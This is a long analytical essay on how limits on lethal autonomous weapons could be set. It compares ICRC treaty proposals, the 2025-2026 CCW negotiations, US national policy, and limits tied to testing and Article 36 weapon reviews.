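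The protocol lets an army lay other anti-personnel mines by hand without such mechanisms if it marks and fences the area and has soldiers monitor it. The army may stop only if enemy action forces it to give up control of the area, and it must start again if it returns. The protocol gives no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines, but as far as feasible they must have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that makes them stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose. The ICRC's proposal for unsupervised autonomous weapons follows that wording closely.

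The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area. It exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is built to detect and attack a single target object, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The convention sets no maximum failure rate.

| Rule | What it requires when control ends | Figures |
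|---|---|---|
| Hague VIII, unanchored sea mines | The mine becomes harmless | One hour |
| Hague VIII, anchored sea mines | The mine becomes harmless once it breaks loose | Immediately |
| Amended Protocol II, scattered anti-personnel mines | Self-destruction with a backup | At most 10% live after 30 days and 0.1% after 120 days |
| Amended Protocol II, hand-laid anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms | Fencing and monitoring until the enemy takes the area | None |
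| Cluster munitions convention, exempted weapons | Electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation | Fewer than ten submunitions; no failure rate |

These rules work fairly well for weapons that an army leaves behind, but they help much less when the situation changes while a weapon is still meant to be live. A mine working as designed on its third day can kill a farmer who has just come home, because its timer can't respond to his return. The ICRC notes that an overwhelming majority of states came to see such measures as insufficient for anti-personnel mines, and a 1997 treaty banned these mines altogether. The history of mines therefore supports two of the ICRC's proposals, a timer for weapons that nobody can supervise and a ban on weapons that people set off.

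It offers less support for fixed limits on a whole operation. The percentages describe how a device performs, which engineers can test before a war. None of the figures in the table limits how many square kilometres a commander may cover. The limit of fewer than ten submunitions comes closest to a cap on strikes, but it applies to each munition, and a force can fire as many munitions as it has.

Negotiators also cannot simply copy the old figures. Suppose the munitions in the evacuation example from the previous section lose their link and keep searching for targets for an hour, the maximum that the 1907 convention allows a drifting mine. With the same invented numbers, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 18%. If they had to stop after five minutes, it would be under 2%. The ICRC calls the older rules "indicative baselines" and says that new ones must take account of how autonomous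 weapons function.

The ICRC also argues that weapons bans work better when armies do not yet rely on the weapon. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868, and later blinding laser weapons, before armies had fielded either, and the ICRC counts these among the most successful bans. Military powers have been much more reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their possible enemies do. It is too late for such an early ban on autonomous weapons that target military equipment, since armies have used them for years, but the ICRC thinks there is still time to ban those that target people.

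### What the negotiators kept and cut

From 2024 to 2026, the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts under the CCW, worked on elements of a possible agreement. Its draft of December 2025 proposed the limits described in the previous section, but in soft terms. States "should" ensure human control through these measures, among others. For stopping a weapon, the draft provided for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruction or similar mechanism. A state could apparently satisfy that clause with a timer alone, even where supervision was feasible. The ICRC accepts the timer only where supervision isn't feasible.

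Under the draft, states were also to restrict use to "military objects". The ICRC cites this clause as an earlier version of its own restriction to military objectives by nature. The draft's wording is broader, because a requisitioned truck might well count as a military object while soldiers are using it.

A new draft followed in July 2026. According to the ICRC, it no longer included the restriction on targets and did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC asked for both rules but still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. It particularly wanted to keep the detailed measures on human control and a paragraph that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

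The last session was difficult. The document list of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, includes a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The official date of adoption is 4 September, but the group finished in the early hours of 5 September, and a United Nations transcript of the evening meeting on 4 September records the chair's proposal to "stop the clock". The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

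Human Rights Watch calls the result "significantly watered down" and says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The paragraph on predictability no longer contains the references that the ICRC had wanted to keep. Human Rights Watch also says that references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons were cut.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
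|---|---|---|
| Types of target | States should limit them and restrict use to "military objects" | The July draft had dropped the restriction, and there is no report of its return |
| Duration, area and number of strikes | States should limit all three; no figures | No reported cut |
| Intervention | Timely deactivation, a self-destruction or similar mechanism, or both | No reported cut |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | No reported ban |
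| Predictability and reliability | No explicit requirement, though users had to be able to anticipate effects | The July draft had added one, and the final report removed it |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Removed |
| Applicable law | International law, especially IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |

Neither Human Rights Watch nor the group's chair mentions a change to the limits on duration, area and number of strikes, or to the clause on stopping a weapon. The chair told a later meeting that the report still specifies how people exercise control, according to the earlier United Nations transcript. The limits have therefore probably survived in some form, but they were only recommendations, so a change of wording could matter a great deal.

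Dropping the predictability requirement also affects commanders. Human Rights Watch says the report keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL, so commanders still need to know what a weapon will do. But much of that knowledge comes from the people who design and test the weapon, and the report now requires less of them.

How broadly the text applies depends partly on its definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the final evening that the definition is based on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. He also distinguished between a particular group of targets, such as an enemy formation that officers have identified, and a category within which the weapon picks its own targets. A weapon sent against a category falls under the definition, but his explanation seems to leave room to exclude one sent against a particular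 formation. If so, the rules would cover a munition sent to attack any tank in an area but might not cover the same munition sent after one tank company, even though that company could scatter into a village before the munition arrives.

### The November 2026 conference

Support for a treaty grew quickly during these talks. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 by August 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half of its members. In November, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These counts come from supporters of a treaty and do not all measure the same thing, since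 a state can favour a binding instrument without accepting this draft.

The group had asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to decide the group's future work by consensus, so a majority would not be enough. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a binding agreement. The conference did not launch them, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), and campaigners blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers.

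The five-day conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that a binding protocol is still possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported a call in a General Assembly committee a month earlier to negotiate an instrument.

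The new mandate goes further than the old one, which called only for "elements" of an instrument. But Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the open issues, and the new mandate leaves the most important one, whether the rules will be legally binding, until the end. For now, the decision places no limits on commanders beyond existing law and their own state's orders.

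### Changing a limit under a treaty

If states adopted binding limits, a commander could set tighter ones and later relax them, but only up to the treaty's cap. Suppose a treaty let a certain munition fly unsupervised for at most one hour, and the commander ordered half an hour. If the area was emptier than expected, the commander could extend the flight to as much as an hour, but 90 minutes would be illegal however good the reasons. If civilians approached, the commander would have to shorten the flight or end it.

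The ICRC wants the new rules to add to existing IHL, not replace it, so an attack that stayed under the cap could still be unlawful, just as an attack that stays within an order can be now. If a commander operating under a one-hour cap learned after ten minutes that families were crossing the area, the remaining fifty minutes would not justify continuing the attack.

Some of the proposed limits, such as the requirement that no civilians be present, have no number to adjust and are either met or not. Under existing law, a commander who sees a farmer near a column of tanks must weigh the expected harm to the farmer against the advantage of destroying the tanks, and may sometimes lawfully attack. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous munition would have to stop. This rule is much easier to apply during an operation, when there may be no time to weigh harm against advantage. It also protects the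 farmer better than current law does, and the ICRC acknowledges that some of its proposals may go beyond existing IHL.

The drawback is that the tanks may get away. The commander could still attack them with a weapon that a person aims, subject to the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions, but such a weapon may not be available and may not be any safer for the farmer.

### Can one rule suit every theatre?

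One objection is that no single time limit suits every situation. A gun that protects a warship from missiles may have to stay ready for weeks on an empty ocean, so a one-day limit would interrupt it for no benefit. The same limit would leave a loitering munition in the air far too long over a suburb, where it may become dangerous within minutes.

Supporters of a treaty have a fairly good reply to this version of the objection, because they are not proposing one number for all weapons. The ICRC's list requires limits on time, area and strikes but leaves the figures open, as did the December draft. If states later want figures, they could set them for each type of weapon. The landmine rules already set strict percentages for scattered anti-personnel mines and none for scattered anti-vehicle mines.

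This flexibility would let a state choose a limit of 30 days and say it had complied with a treaty that merely requires some limit on duration. The firm limits in the ICRC's proposal concern what autonomous weapons may target and where they may be used. They could not target people, or objects that are military only because of their use, location or purpose, and they could not be used where civilians are present. The objection applies to these limits as well. In a city they would rule out nearly every use of an autonomous weapon, and even in open country they would rule out attacks on infantry, most bridges and requisitioned trucks.

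The ICRC would exclude cities because it considers proportionality particularly difficult to judge there in advance, since soldiers and civilians live close together and damage to power or water supplies can spread. It also observes that bans on anti-personnel weapons have not stopped armies from developing similar weapons for use against equipment. This suggests that limits need not halt technological development, but it is little evidence of what an army would lose in battle. If the enemy jams every link to a piloted drone, an autonomous weapon may be the only one that can reach an infantry position. The ICRC's paper does not estimate how often this would happen or how serious the military disadvantage would be.

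It also replies that leaving each state to work out the limits creates problems of its own. The ICRC thinks that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of the limits it wants, but states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. Austria told the September meeting that it feared "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript. There was some evidence of this when the final report was adopted. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye said for the record that the text's "must" clauses bind each state only as far as its existing obligations do, and that accepting them does not make them settled customary law.

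Even a complete set of treaty limits would leave out many uses of military AI. The ICRC's paper excludes decision-support systems, and the experts' mandate covers only autonomous weapons. A headquarters barred from sending autonomous munitions after the trucks on the supply road could still have software list the trucks and a pilot approve a strike on one every minute. The treaty's caps would not apply, even though the pilot might have little more information about each truck than the munition's sensors would have provided.

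## The case for leaving limits to commanders under existing law

The United States, Russia and Türkiye agree with the ICRC that IHL governs autonomous weapons, but they think the law leaves the choice of limits to each state and its commanders. On this view, a treaty that set the same limits for everyone would either repeat the law or make it harder to apply sensibly.

Russia told other CCW members in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. It said that states should decide for themselves how people control these weapons, and claimed that the weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm.

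Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it does not want the experts' work to lead to a binding instrument. A second United Nations transcript records its view that human control does not have to be constant or direct in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may perform functions by itself within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. By that standard, the munitions on the supply road were arguably still under human control at noon, because they were within the area and hours that the commander had set. The ordinary rules on precautions would determine whether the commander should have stopped them.

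The United States is more open to further international work, but wants that work to explain the existing rules. It asked the September meeting to clarify how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and which specific measures states should take to comply. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they comply. India made a similar proposal and warned that members face "different security realities".

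### Four premises and what would make them false

*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) sets out the American position and defends much of it. West, a Canadian law professor who served ten years as an armoured officer, concludes from the legal literature that armed forces can follow IHL with AI at least as well as with other modern technology, and that existing law can hold people responsible for violations.

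Whether an attack is lawful depends on its circumstances. The United States therefore told the expert group in 2018 that no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every weapon, every battlefield or even every function of one weapon. It prefers "judgment" to "control" because an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly.

This premise is false for any use that is unlawful in all circumstances. IHL already recognises some of these, such as attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific target, and the dispute over weapons that target people is largely about whether using them is also unlawful in all circumstances. Even where the premise is true, it shows only that a fixed limit cannot replace a commander's judgement, which is not a reason to do without fixed limits.

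Next comes the claim that a fixed cap may push a commander towards a less accurate weapon. Suppose that munitions that circle for two hours have a 5% chance of a wrongful strike, as in the first plan in the earlier calculation. A treaty caps their flight at half an hour, and the tanks they are looking for do not leave their village in that time. The commander uses artillery instead, which has a 20% chance of hitting an occupied farmhouse beside the tanks. The cap has made the danger to civilians four times as great. If the commander has a piloted drone with a 1% chance of a wrongful strike, however, the same cap reduces the danger by four fifths. (All these numbers are invented.)

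The second premise therefore depends on what other weapons the commander has and on whether the autonomous weapon really is more accurate in those conditions. Accuracy here means both choosing the right target and hitting it, since a munition can land within a metre of its aim point and still hit the wrong truck. A cap also never forces anyone to fire artillery at a village. If the only remaining weapon would cause excessive harm, the commander must let the tanks go, which is a military loss but not a humanitarian one unless the tanks go on to shell civilians. Russia's statement gave no figures on any of this. West's conclusion is about whether compliance is possible, which is easier to show than that these weapons usually spare more civilians.

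The third premise, that commanders know the situation best, is false when the important facts are in a test report they have never seen or reach headquarters only after the strike. Commanders know more about the road than diplomats in Geneva do, but they may know much less about the software, because engineers measured its error rate somewhere else, perhaps years before. Their knowledge of the road also goes out of date during a long flight.

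West partly accepts this. She thinks commanders need predictable systems, training and discipline before they can be expected to rely on AI for which they are legally liable. She also cites Heather Roff, a researcher on military AI, who argues that people must understand how a weapon will behave in realistic conditions to exercise human judgement, which requires adequate testing. The discretion West defends therefore depends on work that commanders cannot do alone.

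The last premise is that a person remains responsible. West relies on two kinds of responsibility. Under command responsibility, superiors can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Under state responsibility, a state answers for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

Both kinds of responsibility could fail to cover a wrongful strike. Software is not a subordinate that can commit a crime, and a commander who made an honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a criminal either. If the tester, the staff officer who wrote the target profile and the commander each knew only part of the problem, it may be hard to show that any of them should have prevented the strike. The state may not have broken IHL either if it took all feasible precautions. The premise is most plausible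 where forces record who set each limit and what they knew. It is not an argument against a treaty, since a commander would be just as responsible under a one-hour cap as without one.

### What the American directive requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is the best-known attempt to put this view into practice. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive bans no particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense at the time. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to do so with "appropriate care".

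The directive requires testing and training to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within the time, geographic area and other relevant constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive gives no figures for time or area, so a weapon that flies for ten minutes and one that flies for ten days could both comply, as long as each stays within what its commander intended.

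This rule would require a munition to stop or request instructions if a navigation fault carried it away from the supply road. It would not protect the families who arrived at noon, because the commander intended the munitions to attack trucks on that road until dusk. If the commander had also set a limit on civilian traffic, the munitions would have needed sensors to measure it.

The directive also covers changes to the weapon itself. After the first round of operational testing, engineers must test any further change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. For software, this includes regression testing, which repeats old tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. Engineers must also look for new operating states, or modes of behaviour, that the change may have introduced.

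Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but not the legal review. France and the United States told the September meeting that the expert group still has work to do on reviews of modified weapons, so other states may have no comparable rule.

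The directive may soon change. In May 2026, a senator suggested to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that it had not kept pace with a proposed increase in one autonomous weapons programme's funding from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, and that he expected policy to change more often in future, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

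On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires that AI systems be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change a system that American forces depend on. This keeps suppliers from imposing their own limits during an operation.

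The deadline for the update was 3 September, but there was no public report of a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update could settle some definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening them because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

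Supporters of national policy see a yearly review as an advantage, because a treaty that needs consensus could take a decade to catch up with the technology. But a yearly review also means the American government can loosen the limits every year without anyone else's consent.

### What Congress has made law

A statute is harder to change than a directive, but recent American statutes on the subject mainly require the Pentagon to report information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of a change to the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Neither provision restricts how commanders may use these weapons.

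The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 would go much further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons and military AI would need

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system;
- a way to intervene or end the system's operation, and a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

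The bill would also turn the directive's review process into law, create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces that phrase to a provision by Senator Mark Kelly.

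Apart from the nuclear clause, these rules cover the equipment and information commanders must have. The reported provisions include no maximum flight time or area, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill is therefore closer to the American position at the CCW than to the ICRC's, although it would make part of the American position binding at home. Much would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

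None of this is law yet. The House passed its own bill in July, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate failed to start debate on its version. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise by 17 November. Both bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass a final text before 3 January 2027.

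### Rules of engagement and weapons control orders

Rules of engagement, not directives or statutes, set out what a unit may attack in a given operation. A government or its defence ministry normally approves them, and in NATO operations the member governments do so together. The rules then pass down the chain of command, and each level can add restrictions for its own area. Legal advisers check the rules against IHL.

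Under the 2005 edition of the American standing rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon unless a higher authority has restricted its use or reserved the decision to use it. Subordinate commanders may make the rules stricter but not more permissive. If they restrict something that the Secretary of Defense has approved, they must report it to the Pentagon, since extra caution can affect the mission.

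A commander who needs more permission has to ask for it. Suppose the rules let the munitions on the supply road fly only until dusk, and intelligence suggests the enemy will now move its trucks at night. The commander sends up a request naming the rule, the proposed change and why the mission needs it. The next headquarters has no authority over night strikes, so it adds its opinion and passes the request on. A joint headquarters allows flights until ten o'clock, but only on the northern four kilometres, where a curfew keeps civilians off the road, and only while an operator watches the video. The commander issues a new order, and the crew changes the munitions' settings to match. If families appear at nine, the commander can stop the flights at once without asking anybody.

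This process can adapt to local facts in a way that a treaty can't, but its results depend on the information in the request. If nobody tells the joint headquarters that people are breaking the curfew, it may set conditions carefully and still wrongly assume that people are obeying it.

Weapons control orders are much quicker to change. An air defence headquarters can switch all its batteries from one order to another with a short radio message. Units commonly use three orders. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. IHL still protects a civilian airliner under "weapons free", so a commander can use that order lawfully only with good reason to believe that no airliners are near.

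### The Political Declaration

The United States has also tried to spread its approach abroad without a treaty. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding list of ten measures. Unlike the CCW talks, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. West counted 54 endorsing states in September 2024; Russia was not among them. Canada and Portugal were then leading a working group on what the accountability measures require in practice.

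One of those measures asks people to use military AI with "appropriate care", a phrase that also appears in the American directive. West notes that this is not an established legal standard. She takes it to mean a conscious decision about a particular use, based on what the system does, the user's training, the target, the surroundings and IHL. Another measure calls for training so that users understand a system's limitations and do not trust its output too readily.

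The declaration also covers systems that go wrong after deployment. It calls on states to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond to unintended behavior, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system. For systems that keep learning, states should check that critical safety features have not deteriorated, for instance through monitoring.

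These measures suit changing conditions better than a fixed time limit does, because they respond to what the system is doing. But the declaration uses "should" throughout and gives deactivation only as an example of a safeguard, so a weapon that nobody can switch off after launch would not clearly breach it. The measures also would not have stopped the munitions on the supply road, because at noon those munitions were behaving exactly as their makers intended. The declaration's current standing in Washington is also uncertain, since the June memorandum on military AI does not mention it.

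### Pressure and secrecy

Critics of leaving limits to commanders expect them to loosen those limits when they badly need a target destroyed, and doubt that anyone outside the armed forces would find out. Armed forces have loosened limits during past wars, and American policy shows signs of pressure even before an operation begins. In September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The order leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and allows conditional or time-limited approvals, so limits remain. But it makes refusing a request more troublesome than approving one, because anyone who refuses must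 sign an explanation.

Outsiders often can't read the rules either. In April 2026, the American military revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. The new text includes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but outsiders have no way to check these claims.

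A survey of Pentagon officials provides somewhat better evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets are in a memo and are not a binding instruction. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow them, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that unmonitored weapons are in use. It does cast doubt on the third premise, because a commander can hardly know best about a system that nobody is monitoring.

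Defenders of commanders' discretion can answer that a treaty would face the same pressure. A commander willing to ignore the law on proportionality may also ignore a one-hour cap, and inspectors cannot see from outside whether a munition's software is set to one hour or three. This reply is strong on verification but weaker on pressure, because a fixed rule is harder to argue away. A determined commander can dispute a legal adviser's opinion that an attack would be excessive, but the adviser can use a clock to show that the hour is up. Some breaches would also be easier to prove afterwards. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, a recovered munition whose target profile is a human shape would be good evidence of a violation, and investigators would not need to know what the commander had expected.

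The American proposal for voluntary exchanges is meant to build confidence without such a treaty. States would explain how they carry out their obligations, and others could compare this with their own practice, but each state would choose what to leave out. Türkiye has already said on record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. An outsider would need both, among other things, to find out what a weapon will mistake for a tank.

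## Limits that depend on how the system was tested

A third view of military AI holds that an operational limit should follow from evidence about how a system performs, and should lapse when that evidence no longer applies. Engineers can test a weapon to measure, at least roughly, what it will mistake for a tank. If they have tested the armour-seeking munition only over desert, in daylight and against tanks without camouflage, then under this view a commander may use it only in those conditions until somebody tests it in others.

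The third view differs from a treaty cap, which stays the same however well a weapon performs, and from full discretion, which lets a commander set limits without seeing test data. It is still partly compatible with both, because a treaty could require testing and the American directive already requires new tests after changes to a weapon. The third view's main legal basis is the review that states carry out before they field a weapon.

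### What reviewers examine

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The word "some" allows reviewers to approve a weapon with conditions.

In the SIPRI study *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) list what reviewers typically consider: the payload, including how far its effects spread and how long they last; how the weapon delivers that payload and whether anyone can direct it at a specific target; and the intended use. Reviewers have to consider these together. For example, a small warhead may be acceptable 200 metres from a village only if the munition recognises tanks reliably.

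Whether a weapon passes review can depend on its intended use. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers give the example of the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli cities during the Gulf War. Iraq was widely condemned for these attacks, but the same missile might pass a review if its designers meant it only for places without civilians. Likewise, software that is bad at telling military from civilian objects may be acceptable in a weapon that operates underwater. Reviewers therefore approve a weapon for certain circumstances, and the approval means little in others.

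Reviewers must decide for themselves what level of performance is good enough, and they disagree about legal questions that no test can answer. An attacker must direct a weapon at a "specific military objective", but legal experts at a 2022 SIPRI workshop were divided on what that means for autonomous weapons. Some thought it could be a class of targets, such as tanks, while others thought it had to be one particular target. Two reviewers could therefore read the same test report on the munition, and one could approve it for open desert while the other rejected it everywhere.

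Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, has argued for a "functional" approach to reviews. When a machine takes over a task that IHL regulates, such as telling soldiers from civilians, reviewers would assess both what the weapon does on impact and how well the machine performs that task. Kwik and colleagues similarly argue that if a force leaves a stage of targeting to AI, somebody must show that the AI can carry out the legal tests for that stage.

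### How conditions reach the commander

A condition in a review protects nobody unless it reaches the people who use the weapon. It can reach them through manuals, training, rules of engagement or the weapon's own settings. Participants in the SIPRI workshop thought that a user should know at least

- which kinds of people or objects the weapon could strike during its mission;
- what influences whether and when it strikes;
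- which features of the environment affect how it works;
- how and when the user can intervene;
- the facts needed to judge whether the attack is lawful;
- the risk of malfunction and of striking the wrong target.

The testers have to provide the error rates and explain the effects of the environment. Several participants thought it unrealistic to expect users to understand the programming in depth.

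The wording of a condition also matters, because "not in degraded visibility" could mean different things to different crews. "Not when you can't see the ridge two kilometres away" is cruder, but a crew can check it in a few seconds.

The United Kingdom's general policy on turning such evidence into practice is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It applies to all defence projects that include AI, from logistics software to weapons, and covers verification, validation and the modification of systems already in use. The ministry uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice.

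JSP 936 does not list acceptable systems, because the ministry thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. The ministry expects teams to modify a system, or the larger system around it, until people have meaningful control, and it accepts that this may change the operational parameters. A weapon that proves hard to supervise could therefore be limited to a smaller area or a shorter flight.

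The Ministry of Defence describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. Under the policy, teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. In a 2025 report, the ministry still called the 2024 policy its principal framework for AI. It had promised a review at least every two years, so the next one was due by November 2026. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer who oversees compliance.

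Australia is a party to the Protocol and reviews its weapons under Article 36, but formal doctrine has not yet given its units procedures for putting policy into practice. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five drafts to fill this gap. Until such procedures are adopted, a commander may know the national policy on human oversight but have no written drill for when a condition no longer holds.

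### Which changes call for a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but doesn't specify how much change makes an old weapon new. On the third view, a change makes a weapon new if it affects something reviewers relied on. The size of the change is a poor guide, since a few lines of code can alter what a munition recognises.

| Change | What it may invalidate | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
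| New battery with the same flight time | Nothing that affected the conditions | A routine check |
| Larger warhead | The expected harm around each target | New review |
| Retrained recognition software | Error rates for all types of vehicle | Repeat tests, and a new review if the results are worse |
| Move from desert to farmland | Error rates and assumptions about traffic | Tests in farmland and new conditions |
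| Video-search tool used to choose targets | The purpose that reviewers approved | New review |

A software update in the middle of a campaign is probably the most common of these problems. Imagine that the enemy welds metal cages onto its tanks, and the munition now recognises only 40% of them. The manufacturer retrains the software on pictures of caged tanks and sends an update two weeks later. The new version finds 85% of the caged tanks. But a farm trailer with a hay rack may now look more like a tank to the software than it did before, and the chance of striking such a trailer may have risen from 5% to 15% without anyone noticing. (These figures are invented.)

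The old limits were based on tests of the old version, so engineers would have to repeat the tests on civilian vehicles before the commander applies those limits to the new one. If the error rate is still 5%, the reviewers can confirm their conclusions quickly, but at 15% they would have to reconsider the conditions. Meanwhile, the commander could keep using the old version, or use the new one only where there is no farm traffic or where a person approves each strike. Civilian software companies often release a product and correct its errors later through updates. Assaad and Dorsey warn against simply copying this practice for military systems, whose errors may kill people before they are corrected.

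A system that keeps learning in the field is harder to limit, because it may no longer match the version engineers tested. The experts at the SIPRI workshop disagreed about such systems. At least a handful thought that software that changes its own parameters during use makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC leans toward this view. A few others replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if engineers had tested the ability to learn and lawyers had reviewed it before deployment.

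That reply is plausible when the system gets good feedback, but a munition often would not. If it learns mainly from confirmed hits on tanks, it may start striking on weaker evidence, because it gets no report when it hits a tractor by mistake. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that one review before deployment is no longer enough for systems that adapt, and that states may need continuous or repeated reviews.

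A simpler solution is to have the munitions record data in flight while their software stays fixed. Engineers would then retrain the software at base, test the result and release it as a new version, so the case would become an ordinary update. This would be slower. If the enemy changes its camouflage every three days and testing takes a week, the tested version will always be out of date. Even then, the commander would know which version was flying and how it had performed in tests.

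In the third case, the weapon stays the same but its environment changes. An army moves its munitions from the desert to a farming region, where combine harvesters are about as large and hot as tanks. The new environment can make the weapon unpredictable, but staff officers may assume that the approval still holds because the hardware and software are the same. Participants in the SIPRI workshop suggested treating the system, its user and its environment as three points of a triangle, each of which affects how predictable the results are.

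If the limit simply lapses, the commander may not use the munitions in the farming region until testing is finished. As with a treaty cap, this could be worse for civilians if the only alternative is less accurate artillery.

Narrowing the permission would make more sense than withdrawing it. The army could fly the munitions over the new region for a day with their warheads disabled and count how many harvesters they mark as targets. Until it had the results, a person would have to approve every strike. If neither the flights nor the approvals were possible, the commander would have no good reason to expect the munitions to do better than artillery, and the stricter rule would be right.

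### Limits that software enforces

So far, these limits depend on people knowing and following them. Engineers can also build some of them into the system. A timer that disarms the munition after half an hour needs only a working clock. A boundary on the map works only if the munition can determine its position, so it may fail if the enemy fakes satellite signals. A rule against striking near civilians needs software that can detect civilians, which is much harder to guarantee.

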